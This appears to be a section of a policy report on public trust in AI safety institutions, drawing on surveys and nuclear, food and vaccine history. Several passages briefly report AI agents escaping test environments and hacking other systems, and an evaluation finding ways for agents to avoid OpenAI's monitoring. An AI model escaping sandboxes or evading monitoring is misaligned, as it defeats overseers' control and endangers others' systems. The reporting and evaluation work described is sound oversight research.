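Critics such as Kayser-Bril say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which still worried participants more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is evidence against distraction in individuals, but that warnings could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

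*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a long warning can change opinions considerably, at least for an hour. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave 97 of the 815 American participants three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. That group's views changed substantially. The questions included the loss of human control and whether safety testing works, but not support for particular rules.

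Many people agree with warnings about AI when polled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with that year's statement on extinction risk from AI, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

People can agree with a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs came first, messages about children also did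 well, and messages about extinction came last.

The researchers take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme must come last even if all six would persuade people. The test also did not measure anyone's opinions before and after seeing the messages. The result gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction reduce support for safety rules.

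Events have since weakened part of the argument. When Navigator Research asked Americans to choose five priorities for the president and Congress, the share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The steepest rise coincided with Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. But it also followed the attack on Hugging Face and came in the middle of an election campaign, so nobody can say how much the warnings contributed.

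None of these studies tested whether people would accept a safety measure after seeing a warning or an assurance about AI prove wrong. The closest evidence still comes from the experiments with imaginary vaccines, in which overconfident speakers lost somewhat more trust than careful ones.

### Applying the earlier cases to AI

The histories of nuclear power, food and vaccines suggest that public acceptance of a safety institution may depend on who vouched for it early on, whether it also promotes the technology, whether it can admit a mistake without losing its purpose, and which groups already reject it. Conclusions about AI safety institutions are inferences from those cases, because none of these institutions has yet had to ask the public to cooperate after a disaster.

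### Companies that regulate themselves

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause because it had concluded that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

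Revising a safety policy does not have to damage trust. The biologists at Asilomar said in advance that they expected to relax their rules, and they did so as the danger appeared smaller. Anthropic, however, withdrew its promise to pause while its chief executive was saying that the danger had grown. People may see this as a failure of integrity, which better engineering would not repair. Still, openly withdrawing a promise is better than leaving it in place with no intention of keeping it.

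On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they suggested using perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

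Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

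A competitor criticised the idea in public and supplied numbers, which is healthy. But hardly anyone outside the industry could check whether a company had kept to such a limit. Suzuki's criticism of Japan's new nuclear regulator suggests another danger, that people will treat passing the test as proof of safety and stop looking for problems the test doesn't cover.

Self-regulation would require companies to restrain the products they sell, and admitting that a model was unsafe could drive away customers and investors. In the United States, it nevertheless has Trump's support. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports his statement that several large developers had accepted voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements specified no consequences for breaking them. Trump's support may not help much, since EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's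 Handling of Artificial Intelligence* found that only 26% of registered voters approved of how he had dealt with AI. If a participating company causes serious harm, the public will have little reason to accept a second voluntary promise.

### Government technical institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Both relied on companies to provide access voluntarily, and neither could initially block a release. Both were part of government departments that promote the technology industry, an arrangement similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power. The resemblance is partial because the commission licensed reactors and vouched for their safety, whereas a testing institute can simply publish its findings.

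That should make it easier for an institute to admit mistakes. If it overlooks a dangerous ability in one model, it can improve the test without having to withdraw a licence. The risk is that others will overstate its findings. British ministers quoted Southwood's estimate of the BSE risk without the warning that came with it. A minister or a company could just as easily report "we found no dangerous ability in these tests" as "the government has found this model safe". An institute could protect itself by refusing to call any model safe, just as Shunichi Tanaka refused to call Japan's reactors safe.

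Both main parties have so far supported the British institute. A Conservative government founded it, and in February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious threats such as crime and weapons. The American institute began under President Biden. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said its standards would no longer limit innovators.

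An institute whose purpose changes with the president is likely to gain one party's trust as it loses the other's. Secrecy could make this worse. WHO's secrecy about its emergency advisers fed suspicion in 2009, and International Business Times noted in October that the White House had completed a new AI framework but not published its rules.

### Independent evaluators

Independent experts were the most popular choice in the Navigator Research survey, but most respondents probably had no particular organisation in mind. Bisconti gave a similar caution about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's good ratings.

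The work of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, shows both the value of outside evaluators and their dependence on companies. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

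In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

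Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and trust Anthropic not to have hidden anything merely because it was embarrassing. The fluoride toxicology report drew similar suspicions even though there was a legitimate reason to delay it. Letting a third party, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, inspect the redactions would reduce this problem.

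METR sells no AI models and can correct a mistaken estimate without undermining its purpose. But companies can refuse future access, which gives any evaluator a reason to soften its criticism, even if METR has not done so. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less need to stay on good terms with the companies. People who share Karpf's view may also reject evaluators as members of the same intellectual movement as the people they evaluate.

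### Regulators with legal force

The European Commission has such a right. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems.

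The Commission also promotes the AI industry. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. After the BSE crisis, the EU made an authority separate from the Commission responsible for assessing food risks. For AI, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers, but the Commission itself investigates the makers of general-purpose models and decides what to do. If it cleared a European company and fined an American one, people could reasonably ask whether it was enforcing the rules or promoting European industry.

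The AI Act, however, does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before its release. The Commission can therefore act against a model without contradicting an earlier assurance, unlike the nuclear regulators who had licensed the reactors they later had to criticise. Promising control that it lacks would be a greater risk to its credibility. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If a court agreed, Europeans would learn that the law did not apply to one of the most alarming incidents so far.

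Von der Leyen vouched for the extinction warning in 2023, so critics may hold that against the Commission if the warning comes to look like a false alarm. The law would still have a purpose, because it also covers present uses of AI. Existing political divisions may matter more. Pew Research Center found that about seven in ten Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI, but the share was only 43% among people who favour the right-wing party Alternative for Germany and 78% among everyone else. In Greece and Italy, only about four in ten people trusted the EU to regulate AI.

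The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress had passed no law regulating AI by October 2026, according to 商傳媒. A new American agency would start without a record of failed assurances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Food Standards Agency both did reasonably well after governments separated regulation from industry promotion, but each followed an agency that had already lost credibility. If the United States created an AI agency before a disaster forced it to, that agency would not benefit from comparison with a discredited predecessor.

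### International agreements

AI companies were early supporters of international control. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, so a faithful copy would have the same conflict between promotion and regulation that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission.

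Governments have agreed more easily that AI is a concern than on what they are obliged to do about it. The United States and China both signed the 2023 declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a milder statement.

An international agreement would most need support from the Chinese and American publics, but Chinese and American respondents were the only ones in Lundgren and Tallberg's study who did not prefer international rules. In the Pew survey, only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, so an agreement that relied on each country's promise to comply would be hard to defend to American voters. They might accept one with inspections, although AI is harder to detect than uranium.

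*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from earlier attempts to control nuclear weapons. In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. One work in the review concludes that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and argues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By analogy, China might reject limits on AI proposed while American companies were ahead, even if the Americans were sincere.

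Mistakes in a treaty would also be slow to correct. The threshold of 10²³ operations that The Future Society proposed in 2023 was already out of date at the time. A national regulator can replace a figure like that in months, but changing a treaty may require the consent of every government that signed it, including some that benefit from the error.

### Where the analogy is weak

About one in four American adults use a chatbot every day, according to the Pew Research Center (2026), so they can compare what companies say with what the product does. Most people never handled reactor fuel, and Europeans who avoided GM food had no chance to get used to it. Daily use could make people's trust in AI depend less on official assurances. But using a chatbot teaches people little about rare disasters, and it has not made them satisfied with the present rules. In the survey Millman describes, 73% of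 daily users said the government did too little to regulate AI, nearly as many as the 76% of people who never use it.

The harms from AI are also more varied than a nuclear meltdown or a brain disease. When Navigator Research asked people for their two main concerns, 44% chose safety and security (including cyberattacks, weapons and threats to humanity), 35% chose the economy, and 35% chose effects on society such as fake content. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more about AI agents acting by themselves. If an assurance about one harm proves wrong, people may still trust advice about the others, just as parents in Britain kept accepting other vaccines during the MMR scare. But the same few companies are involved in most of these harms, which could help distrust spread from one to another.

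Vaccination and evacuation fail if people don't take part. Most AI safety measures under discussion, by contrast, apply to companies, so the public needs only to tolerate their cost and vote for politicians who keep them. In this respect AI resembles recombinant DNA and the year 2000 bug, where early warnings did little lasting damage. That would change if a safety measure took away a service people use every day or made them prove their identity to use it.

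Opinion on AI is less firmly split by party than opinion on vaccines. Even in the autumn polls, most Republicans and most Democrats agreed that AI needs more regulation. An early failure could still entrench a partisan split, but politicians have more room to prevent this than American health officials now have with vaccines.

Finally, nuclear history has known limits as a guide. Hatz lists the main objections:

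- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
- AI is digital and hard to detect.
- Private companies lead its development.
- Experts disagree more about its risks.
- It changes quickly and unpredictably.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make it possible to consider ambitious proposals. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

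That is a fair defence, but the 43 works in her review cannot show that nuclear history is a better guide than any other. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so scholars who examined the comparison and abandoned it would not appear. Much of this literature also concerns weapons and rivalry between states rather than public trust in a regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission's history gives good reason to ask whether an AI regulator also promotes the industry, but it is not a basis for predicting how many people will trust that regulator in twenty years.
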